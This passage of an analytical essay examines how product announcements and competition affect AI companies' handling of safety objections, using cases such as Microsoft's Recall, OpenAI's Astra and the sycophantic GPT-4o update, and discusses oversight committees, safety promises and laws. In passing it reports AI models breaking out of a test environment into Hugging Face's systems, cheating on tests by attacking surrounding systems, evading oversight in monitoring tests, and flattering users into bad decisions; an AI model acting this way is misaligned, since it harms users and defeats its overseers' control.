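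The new computers still went on sale on June 18, without Recall. This resembles the restricted release in the earlier example, and it makes Recall a somewhat weaker counterexample, since Microsoft and its partners avoided the cost of postponing the computers. Still, people had ordered computers that now lacked their main new feature, and Microsoft accepted this rather than ship Recall with known problems.

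### Ten more months of work

In August, Microsoft said testers would get Recall in October, according to GeekWire. It missed that date too, and released the test version on November 22, according to its *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024). General release followed on April 25, 2025, according to Microsoft's *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025). That was 311 days after the original date, and Microsoft still called Recall a preview. Missing one date seems to have made it easier to miss the next, perhaps because Microsoft had already faced most of the embarrassment.

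Microsoft used the delay to redesign Recall thoroughly. *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes the changes. Recall now kept the keys to its encrypted data in a protected part of the computer that even an administrator could not read. It opened the data only after the user signed in, and it limited repeated attempts to access it. By default, it tried to avoid saving passwords and credit card numbers. Users could also remove Recall completely.

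Microsoft said in September that a team of its own hackers had spent months reviewing and attacking Recall's design, and that an outside security firm had reviewed it separately. Much of that work may have come after the May 20 announcement. There is no public account of what Microsoft's security staff thought of Recall before then. Either some of them objected and failed to persuade the company, as outsiders later did, or they all missed a fault that outsiders found in under two weeks.

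Recall was still vulnerable after the redesign. By 2026 criminals had written programs that copied its screenshots and sent them to a remote server, according to GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft's Windows Recall still raises security*. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, had reported further flaws to Microsoft. Fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers could run Recall, which limited the number of people at risk.

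### OpenAI's open-weight model

OpenAI has also postponed products for safety reasons, but in the next two cases it did not clearly break a public promise. One was an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Altman announced on March 31, 2025 that OpenAI would publish it within the year, according to ActuIA's *OpenAI delays launch of its open weight reasoning model again*. In June, for a reason unrelated to safety, he told people to expect it later that summer. His team had done "something unexpected", PhoneArena's *'Something unexpected': OpenAI delays open-weights model, teases surprise twist* reports.

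On July 11 Altman postponed the model again. He wrote that OpenAI had planned to launch it the following week but needed more time for safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". According to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*, the launch date had appeared only in press reports until Altman confirmed it in announcing the delay. He did not know how long the work would take, so The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) described the delay as indefinite.

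The "indefinite" delay lasted about three weeks. OpenAI released the model on August 5 (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). It had missed its private target date but still released the model in the summer, as it had publicly said it would.

A company can switch off a faulty chatbot, but it can't take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote, "This one can't be deprecated," meaning that the company could not retire it later. A company releasing such a model therefore can't launch first and withdraw it later if it proves unsafe, as companies can in the scenario Choi and colleagues describe, so testing before release is worth more.

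OpenAI's safety report on the model describes how staff imitated an attacker by training the model further to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They concluded that it still fell short of the "High" threshold. That April, the *Financial Times* had found that OpenAI had not run this kind of slow test on its newer models. It is unclear whether OpenAI used the three extra weeks for the test, or whether anyone on the safety staff had asked for the delay.

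### The slowdown of Astra

OpenAI first named Astra in public on August 1, 2026, in the third paragraph of a post about mathematics, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Smuggled the Announcement of Astra, Its Next AI Model*. The post called Astra "our next major model" and gave no release date.

Six days later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. Staff had concluded this the night before, based on tests from the previous few days and experts' assessments. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

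The post did not say outright that OpenAI would delay Astra's release, but a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration of its "plans to delay the release" (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the company had delayed parts of both the development and the release. That day OpenAI still declined to say when Astra would arrive (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Two days later, it released the model to a limited group of organizations (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

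OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the slowdown began, but nobody outside the company knows how much sooner it would otherwise have done so. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after some of its other models broke out of a test environment in July and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring its models during training and testing added about 20% to the computing power they used.

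OpenAI reported that Astra was a large improvement over its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. In another test, the models faced very hard or impossible tasks and could cheat by attacking the systems around them. With its usual safeguards off, Sol tried this 56% of the time, while Astra never did. But OpenAI admitted that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, a decline it called serious, and still released the model.

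The Astra delay shows that a warning from inside a company can slow a very valuable product, even in a competitive market. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week of Astra's release. But the staff had advantages. They could compare their results with a threshold that OpenAI had published in advance, the July incident was recent, and OpenAI had not announced a release date. The delay may also have hurt OpenAI less than most delays would, because a company that calls its model dangerously good at hacking is also telling customers how capable it is.

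### Features withdrawn after release

Apple and Google each withdrew a feature that people were already using. In late 2024 Apple began using AI to summarize iPhone notifications, including those from news apps. That December the BBC complained that a summary of its news contained the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering a health insurance executive, had shot himself.

Apple said in early January 2025 that it would make clearer which text came from AI. About ten days later, after more false headlines, it turned off the summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its software, and by the end of the month it had turned them off for everyone. As with Recall, the company tried a small fix first and withdrew the feature when that was not enough. The summaries returned in September 2025 with a warning that they could change a headline's meaning.

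Google's chatbot, soon to be renamed Gemini, began generating images on February 1, 2024. Users found that it drew Nazi-era German soldiers as Black and Asian people, and on February 22 Google stopped it from making pictures of people. The company explained that it had tuned the tool to show a range of people and had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. A few days later, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, said he hoped to restore the function within weeks. His estimate was a kind of public promise, and Google missed it by about five months, beginning to restore the function only in late August.

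Both companies had already released the feature when the complaints arrived, so neither case shows whether an announced date can lead a company to override an objection. The cases do suggest that a company can act quickly when people can capture the fault in a screenshot and share it. Both features were also easy to give up, because few people had bought the phone for its news summaries or chosen the chatbot for its pictures of soldiers.

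### Objections that lost without any promise

Safety objections can fail even when a company has promised nothing, which suggests that announcements may not be the main reason they fail. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, without announcing the update beforehand. The new version had done well in standard tests, and users who tried it in a comparison seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the user data and launched the update.

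The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. People posted examples in which it praised bad business ideas or congratulated someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on April 28. It later wrote that the launch had been the wrong decision and that it had not been testing for sycophancy before release. It promised to block future launches over such concerns, even when other results looked good.

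OpenAI overruled the testers even though it had no announced date to meet. Their objection rested on a feeling, while the measurements favored a product that users seemed to enjoy. This suggests that a company can override an objection because the evidence for it is weak and the product is commercially appealing, even when it has no public promise to keep.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, with almost no notice. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic a year later that OpenAI's leaders had rushed the release after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety roles, didn't realize it had launched. Helen Toner, a former director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of it from Twitter.

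As far as anyone knows, no one's objection was overruled in this case, because some of the people who might have objected did not know about the release beforehand. OpenAI also had little idea how popular ChatGPT would be. It presented ChatGPT as a research preview, based on technology that developers could already use. The highest guess in an office betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week, but ChatGPT had a million within five days. The hurry to release it fits the competition explanation well, since a rival's rumored product was enough to cause it.

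### The cases side by side

In this table, "announced date" includes vague promises such as "in the coming weeks". Delays are measured from the announced date unless otherwise noted.

| Product | Announced date | Who objected | When | Outcome | Length of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Recall | June 18, 2024 | Outside security researchers | Before release | Redesigned, then released | 311 days |
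| Apple's new Siri | No exact day, but advertised from September 2024 | Apple's managers, over quality | Before release | Released late | 18 months from Apple's admission |
| OpenAI's adult mode | December 2025 | Advisers, employees and investors | Before release | Shelved | No release date by September 2026 |
| GPT-4o's voice mode | "Coming weeks" | No named objector; OpenAI cited content and capacity | Before release | Released late | One month at first, until fall for most users |
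| Google's Bard | "Coming weeks" | Employees and risk reviewers | Before release | Released | None |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | Summer 2025 | No named objector; OpenAI cited safety tests | Before release | Released | About three weeks past a private date |
| Astra | None | OpenAI's evaluators and experts | Before release | Released with restrictions | Unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None | OpenAI's researchers | Before release | Dropped | Not applicable |
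| GPT-4o's first release | None until three days before | Safety staff, over the short tests | Before release | Released | None |
| April 2025 update to GPT-4o | None | Expert testers, then users | Before and after release | Released, then withdrawn | None; withdrawal began after three days |
| ChatGPT | None | Nobody on record | Not applicable | Released | None |
| Apple's news summaries | Fall 2024 | The BBC and others | After release | Withdrawn, later restored | Off for nearly eight months |
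| Google's images of people | None | Users | After release | Withdrawn, later restored | Off for six months |

Announcing a release date does not always prevent a company from delaying a feature over safety concerns. In the first row, Microsoft missed its announced date after outsiders found a danger in the feature. OpenAI also missed the month it had announced for adult mode, although its reasons were more mixed.

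### Outside and internal objections

Security researchers forced changes to Recall, and public complaints led Apple, Google and OpenAI to withdraw features within weeks. Employees succeeded less consistently than these outsiders. Their objections to Bard, GPT-4o's first release and the April update failed, but OpenAI heeded its staff's objections to Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra.

The April update allows the closest comparison between internal and public objections, because both were about the same product and came close together. OpenAI overruled its expert testers and launched the update, then gave in to its users three days later. Publicity surely explains part of the difference, since a tester's doubts don't embarrass a company until someone publishes them. But the users also had better evidence than the testers' vague impression, because they had conversations in which ChatGPT was plainly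 giving bad advice.

Recall and Astra suggest that the quality of the evidence matters a lot. Beaumont persuaded people before the release with an attack others could repeat. OpenAI's evaluators had no public campaign behind them, but they had test results and a written threshold. By contrast, the council that opposed adult mode had only a forecast, and OpenAI continued with its plans.

However, an internal objection can fail even when good evidence supports it. On the day of Smith's testimony, ProPublica published the account of Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft employee who said he had discovered a critical flaw in one of the company's existing products. According to TechTarget's summary, he claimed Microsoft dismissed his warnings because of the financial consequences. Russian hackers later exploited the flaw. His objection failed even though the product was already on sale and had no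 launch date to meet.

An announcement may help outside critics. After Microsoft announced Recall, they had four weeks to examine it before anyone's data was at risk. Nobody outside OpenAI had that chance with ChatGPT or the April update. Announcing a product makes it harder to delay, but it also gives critics advance notice, and for a fault that outsiders can demonstrate, the second effect could easily be larger. Advance notice is less likely to help with an AI model that outsiders can't try before it launches.

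### Why the table misleads

Taken at face value, the table suggests that announcing a product makes a delay more likely. Companies had given the public some idea of the timing for six products that raised concerns before release, and they postponed all of them except Bard. Only four products without an earlier public date drew a known objection before release, and OpenAI held back two of them.

Comparing delays to announced and unannounced products is of very little use, because outsiders rarely learn about delays to products that were never announced. When a company misses an announced date, people notice and ask why.

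Publicly known delays can give a misleading picture of how announcements affect safety decisions. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that employees raise safety objections to 200 products with announced dates and 200 without. Companies delay 30 of the announced products (15%) and 60 of the unannounced ones (30%), so announcing a date halves an objection's chance of success. Outsiders see all 30 delays to announced products and learn the reason for each, but they hear about roughly one in ten of the other objections, whether these succeeded or failed. Among the cases they know about, objections succeed about 64% of the time for announced products and 30% for unannounced ones, so announcing a date appears to make an objection more likely to succeed.

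Outsiders would then know of 47 objections to announced products, of which 30 (64%) succeeded, and 20 objections to unannounced products, of which 6 (30%) succeeded. Announcing a date would appear to double an objection's chance of success, although it had actually halved it.

Leaks probably add another distortion, because employees who lose an argument about safety have a reason to talk to a journalist and those who win usually don't. If outsiders heard about only one of the 60 delays to unannounced products and the same 14 failures, they would conclude that employees almost never win such arguments. Much of what the public knows about Bard, GPT-4o and adult mode comes from people who were unhappy with the company's behavior.

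The table also omits products that employees persuaded a company to drop before announcing them. If most successful objections happen at that stage, the announced products are mainly the ones that nobody could stop, or that nobody saw a reason to stop. The sample of companies is also skewed, since eight of the table's 13 rows concern OpenAI and none concerns Anthropic.

The evidence on outside objections also suffers from selection bias. Critics constantly complain about AI products, but a search for delayed or withdrawn features finds only the complaints that worked. A fair estimate of how often outsiders succeed would have to include every public warning that companies ignored, and nobody seems to have counted those.

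Some of the missing cases certainly exist. The two delays that OpenAI's board committee requested, for example, have no rows of their own.

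## Ways to keep the launch decision open after an announcement

### Announcing after the tests

A company can avoid most of the problem by testing a product before announcing it. If the company with the health feature had waited until the end of November to announce it, its testers would have found the dangerous dosing advice before any customer expected a December launch. The chief executive would not have had to break a promise or defend a public prediction, and advisers could still have objected to the feature itself.

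Companies often announce early anyway because it brings in money. Suppose announcing two months ahead wins $30 million in sales that would otherwise go to a rival, and breaking the promise to launch would cost $80 million, as in the earlier example. Announcing early pays on average unless the chance of having to break the promise is above 37.5%. The company might accept an even higher chance, because it could sometimes launch anyway. So a rule to test before announcing probably needs someone to enforce it against the people responsible for sales.

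The rule also wouldn't remove other pressures to launch. OpenAI hadn't announced a date for its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, but still released it despite its expert testers' concerns.

Complete secrecy also shuts out people like the researchers who found Recall's fault in under two weeks. A company could get much of the benefit of both secrecy and outside testing by announcing a product once its own tests are done, several weeks before release, and giving outsiders a working version to attack. Microsoft did something like this on its second attempt at Recall, when volunteers had the feature for five months before its general release.

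### Conditions and staged releases

A company can also announce a condition instead of a date. It might say that the health feature will launch once an independent panel of doctors has found no dangerous advice in 10,000 test conversations. The company could then delay the launch until the feature passed without breaking its promise, so it would lose almost nothing by waiting.

Announcing a condition works best when outsiders can check whether it has been met. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would resume training its most advanced models "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Thomas Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press, 2026). Because the condition depended on OpenAI's own confidence, the company could wait as long as it liked or declare the condition met the next day.

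People may also remember the date and forget the condition. Altman's post about erotica linked the December date to a wider rollout of age checks, but the month got far more attention. Age checks also didn't address the advisers' fear that adults would become dependent on the chatbot.

A staged release gives a product first to a small group and widens access as evidence comes in. It mainly eases the shortage of testing time, because the company can release to some users on the announced date and keep testing before it releases to the rest. A small first group can reveal common faults but will usually miss rare ones. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 20,000, a first group of 1,000 people has a 5% chance of including at least one case. A group of 50,000 has a 92% chance, but by then the company should expect two or three people to have been seriously harmed. A staged release also misses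 slow harms unless the company waits months before the next stage.

### What became of Voice Engine

OpenAI left itself free to wait by previewing Voice Engine without a release date. On March 29, 2024, it described the tool, which could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording, and said it would decide later whether and how to release it widely. A few partners were already using it under rules that required the speaker's consent. OpenAI also urged banks to stop using customers' voices to identify them, which gave the banks some time to prepare.

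OpenAI had planned to launch the tool on March 7, 2024, with set prices and access for up to 100 developers, according to a draft announcement that TechCrunch reported on a year later. OpenAI postponed the launch at the last moment. Because it had not announced the date, it could release a preview three weeks later instead without breaking a public promise.

A year after the preview, OpenAI still had not released Voice Engine widely. It later began offering custom voices to approved business customers, who must supply a recording of the speaker giving consent. The public preview evidently didn't force OpenAI into a quick general release.

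But the case is only modest evidence that undated previews keep the launch decision open. Voice cloning was a side product for OpenAI, and other companies already sold it, so few customers were waiting. An undated preview also doesn't slow a company that wants to hurry. OpenAI wrote that it would release Astra "soon", and a limited group of organizations had the model two days later.

### Techniques for reducing escalation

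Careful wording makes a promise easier to break. It helps less when an executive has come to believe in the product and treats every warning as minor. Psychologists have tested several ways to get such people to respond to bad news.

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared six techniques in an experiment about a failing investment. The full list appears in Pala, Vriens and Vennix's *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*. Three of the techniques reduced the money that people put in after bad results:

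- They set minimum targets in advance and agreed to change course if the project missed them.
- The experimenters made a bad outcome less threatening to them.
- They expected others to judge how well they had made the decision, whatever the result.

People who expected others to judge them on how their original investment turned out became more committed to it. Writing a detailed list of each option's advantages and disadvantages didn't seem to help, and telling people that their decisions revealed their ability wasn't effective.

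A board that judges its chief executive mainly on whether the product arrives in December creates the kind of accountability that increased commitment in the original experiment. The board could instead ask whether the executive followed the agreed procedure for safety objections. But the evidence for this advice is shaky. Two later experiments repeated the original procedure as closely as possible, the second with a stronger manipulation and more participants, and neither found any effect of accountability for outcomes or for procedure.

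In a 1997 study, William Boulding and colleagues tested five procedures on decisions about failing new products, which are closer to launch decisions. According to Pala and colleagues' summary, better information alone did not help because managers distorted it to justify what they had already decided. The most effective procedures were setting a stopping rule beforehand and having someone else make the later decision.

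Pala and colleagues' own experiment gives more reason to think that information helps. Students argued in writing for a supermarket chain's new strategy, learned that it was doing badly, and could then invest up to €1 million more. Those with no help invested €624,000 on average. Those given a list of important factors to monitor invested €489,000, and those given a diagram of how the factors affected one another invested €433,000. The difference between the list and no help could fairly easily be due to chance, and so could the difference between the list and the diagram.

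Before announcing a launch, a company could set a stopping rule by writing down a test score above which it will delay. This limits biased judgment by leaving the executive less to interpret. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks worked roughly this way in the slowdown of Astra.

However, OpenAI had a rule for when to stop but no settled rule for when it could start again. Its framework was supposed to specify safeguards for critical models before any model became that dangerous. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI designated Astra as critical before specifying those safeguards, and argues that the company was improvising them "at the moment of need". When a company has to write its rule for restarting under pressure, the people who want to launch can influence which safeguards count as sufficient. A stopping rule also covers only harms that someone thought of in advance.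 OpenAI, for example, had no test for sycophancy when it released the April 2025 update.

### What bank managers did with bad loans

Banks provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. When a borrower gets into trouble, the bank should set aside money for the expected loss and eventually write the loan off. The manager who approved the loan has a reason to delay both steps, because they mean admitting a mistake.

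Staw, Barsade and Koput followed 132 California banks for nine years in *Escalation at the credit window* (1997). When senior managers left, banks tended to set aside more for loan losses and write off more bad loans. Loan losses did not predict which managers would leave, which makes it less likely that the banks were simply firing people over bad loans.

The new managers may have been biased, though. A new manager can blame old losses on a predecessor, and writing off a great deal at once makes later years look better. Someone who takes over an AI product might likewise drop it too readily, but a company worried about launching too early may find that risk acceptable.

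In *Banking on commitment*, McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) found that new decision-makers and closer monitoring both reduced escalation in commercial lending decisions. But the monitoring also unintentionally made some lenders more committed to a risky borrower. They resisted downgrading the borrower because a downgrade would bring intervention from the bank.

AI companies have the same weakness wherever a danger rating triggers extra scrutiny. A team that knows a "High" rating will bring weeks of review has a reason to decide its model falls just short. OpenAI's staff gave Astra the more serious rating, which is reassuring, but outsiders can't see how many borderline models received the lower one. Raters who don't report to the product's leaders would have less reason to understate the danger.

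Other evidence on changing the decision-maker is mixed. Kenneth Dunegan tested two common pieces of advice in a working organization and found conditional support for separating the first decision from later ones, but none for reducing the risk attached to a project's failure. A 2022 replication by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt tested whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation, and FORRT records its result as mixed.

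Even if a new decision-maker reads the evidence fairly, the company would still lose just as much by missing the announced date. In the earlier example, an unbiased colleague who accepted the testers' estimate of 5% would still launch on time, because the announcement had raised the threshold for delaying to 10%. To choose a delay, the colleague would also have to ignore the company's losses.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

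On paper, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee meets both conditions. Its members don't announce products, and they aren't allowed to consider stockholders' financial interests when making decisions about safety.

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left that September, when the company made it an independent board committee. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders brief the committee on safety tests for major models, and the committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with its concerns. The committee also hears from the safety and security teams, so it might learn of bad news that managers would rather not pass on. It reviewed the results for OpenAI's o1 model before the launch in September 2024.

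The restructuring agreements of October 2025 strengthened these powers. According to Delaware News, the committee can halt a release or require other safeguards. It also has a contractual right to approve the business's actions on safety and security, but Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has never published the contract or explained how broadly it interprets those words. A narrow interpretation might exclude a feature like adult mode, but Kolter seems to favor a broad one. In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), he said the committee's work covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues". The article gives a chatbot that damages people's mental health as an example of what the committee could stop.

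In September 2024 the committee's members were Kolter, Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. It still had four members in November 2025. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business, added Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and later evaluated advanced models for the US government. The foundation named only him and Kolter in its announcement, so it is unclear whether the other three are still serving.

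Christiano's appointment partly answers a complaint that Not For Private Gain made in September 2026. At that time, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the business's board. A director with both roles may have approved the budget and sales plan that a delay would upset, so the person who promised the product and the person who rules on the objection are less separate than they look. Christiano, by contrast, is only a non-voting observer on the business's board.

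The committee is known to have formally used its power only twice, in the two delays that Kolter described in court. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether either delay made the company break a public promise. Beaumont's account attributes the GPT-6.1 Astra decision to the concerns of OpenAI's researchers and does not mention the committee.

The committee is more likely to fail because it is uninformed than because it is weak. Its members work part-time, apparently without their own staff, and depend on OpenAI to tell them what is happening. In July 2026, OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were behind the attack on Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the company had told the committee about the failures that led up to the attack.

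The committee's review also seems to come near the end of a model's development, when the company may already have announced the model. OpenAI could fix this with little effort by consulting the committee before it announces a release date. The discussion would be easier then because the company would not yet have made a public promise that it might have to break.

### Whether safety promises bind a company

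A public safety promise might offset the pressure to launch that a product announcement creates, though not by much if the company can easily break the safety promise. Microsoft's pledge to put security first, for example, gave it a good excuse for missing Recall's announced launch date.

Google's promises to publish safety reports did not delay Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released without one in March 2025. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish such reports for its most powerful models, and it made similar promises through the G7 that year and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, write that a spokesperson called the report "forthcoming" on April 2 and that Google had still not published it a week later. The spokesperson said Google had tested the model before release.

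Anthropic made a more demanding promise in its first safety framework, published in September 2023. It committed to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, and to defining the next level of danger, with tests to warn of it, before building a model at the level below. Anthropic later revised the second commitment, and in May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 without having published the detailed warning tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated.

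The framework still constrained that launch to some extent. Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 even though it could not tell whether the model was capable enough to require them.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. It argued that stopping alone would help nobody, and that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also found that its tests often couldn't show clearly which side of a threshold a model was on. It replaced the commitment with regular public reports on risk and a list of safety goals. It said it would still consider a delay if it was ahead of its rivals and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

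Chris Painter of the research group METR, who had read a draft, told Time that he understood the change but worried about danger rising gradually, with no single moment to set off an alarm. Another objection is that Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the promise. A commitment to pause matters most when rivals keep going, so competition is an odd reason to drop it. Anthropic's best reply is probably that it had hoped other companies and governments would adopt similar rules, and they mostly hadn't.

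OpenAI's promise of computing power was harder for outsiders to check. In July 2023 it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of very advanced AI, over four years. The Next Web describes this as 20% of the company's computing power, and many people understood it that way. But if OpenAI's total grew fivefold, 20% of the 2023 amount would be only 4% of the new total.

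Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. The company dissolved the team that month, less than a year into the four-year period.

| Promise | Who lost something when the company broke or dropped it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's new Siri | Buyers who had paid for phones, and possibly shareholders | Sue for their money |
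| Google's safety reports | Researchers and governments, who lacked information | Complain in public |
| Anthropic's pause | The public, which may face a higher risk | Support stricter laws |
| OpenAI's 20% of computing power | The team's researchers, who lost resources | Resign |

Only the Siri promise was made to paying customers. Someone who faces a slightly higher risk of a disaster can't prove a loss until the disaster happens, and even then the disaster is hard to link to the broken promise. The company also usually saves money by breaking a safety promise, since it launches sooner or keeps its computers for products. Safety promises are therefore much weaker than promises to deliver an advertised feature, even when they are sincere.

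A safety promise is more binding when the party it was made to can enforce it. OpenAI's commitments about its board committee are in a signed agreement with the California Attorney General (2025). A hospital buying the imaginary health feature could similarly write the required tests into its contract. If the company skipped them, the hospital would have grounds to demand its money back.

### Laws and outside auditors

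California can use penalties to enforce some safety promises. But each developer writes its own framework and can keep "changing it as needed", as Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune. The developer must publish any major change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

A company can also choose which of its promises to make legally binding. Not For Private Gain compared the document that OpenAI wrote for California and the European Union with its older Preparedness Framework. The newer document omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level in any of the three tested areas. It also applies mostly to models used outside the company. OpenAI is therefore least likely to be fined for breaking the strictest parts of its policy.

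New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred a company from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that ban.

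Neither law requires state approval before a model launches, so neither gives officials a routine way to stop a launch. The laws affect the launch decision indirectly. A company that must describe its tests publicly may test more carefully, and an employee who objects can point to a written rule.

Unlike a company's own rules, stronger laws could also slow its rivals, which would weaken Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. In August 2026 OpenAI said that California's law should go further, although it had lobbied against the law the year before. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might help prevent a catastrophe but could also hinder OpenAI's competitors.

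Some governments have power over releases. China requires a security assessment before a generative AI service reaches the public, and the European Commission can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model in Europe. A compulsory waiting period would give officials time to act, but in Qi's model, waiting reduces harm only if work continues and the release date can move.

According to Reuters, the White House said on December 3, 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the month. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies may hire auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should measure. The commitments are voluntary. Illinois law will require annual independent audits, but not until 2028.

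An auditor can help with biased judgment by reading the evidence without a stake in the product. The experience of the banks suggests that auditors should see the raw test results as well as the company's ratings, since staff may skew a rating to avoid intervention. It also suggests that auditors should report to someone other than the executive who announced the product. An auditor who finds a serious fault still has to persuade someone who can stop the launch. At OpenAI that could be the board committee, if the report reaches it before the release date. An annual audit would often come too late, because a developer that releases a model every two months will launch about six between audits.
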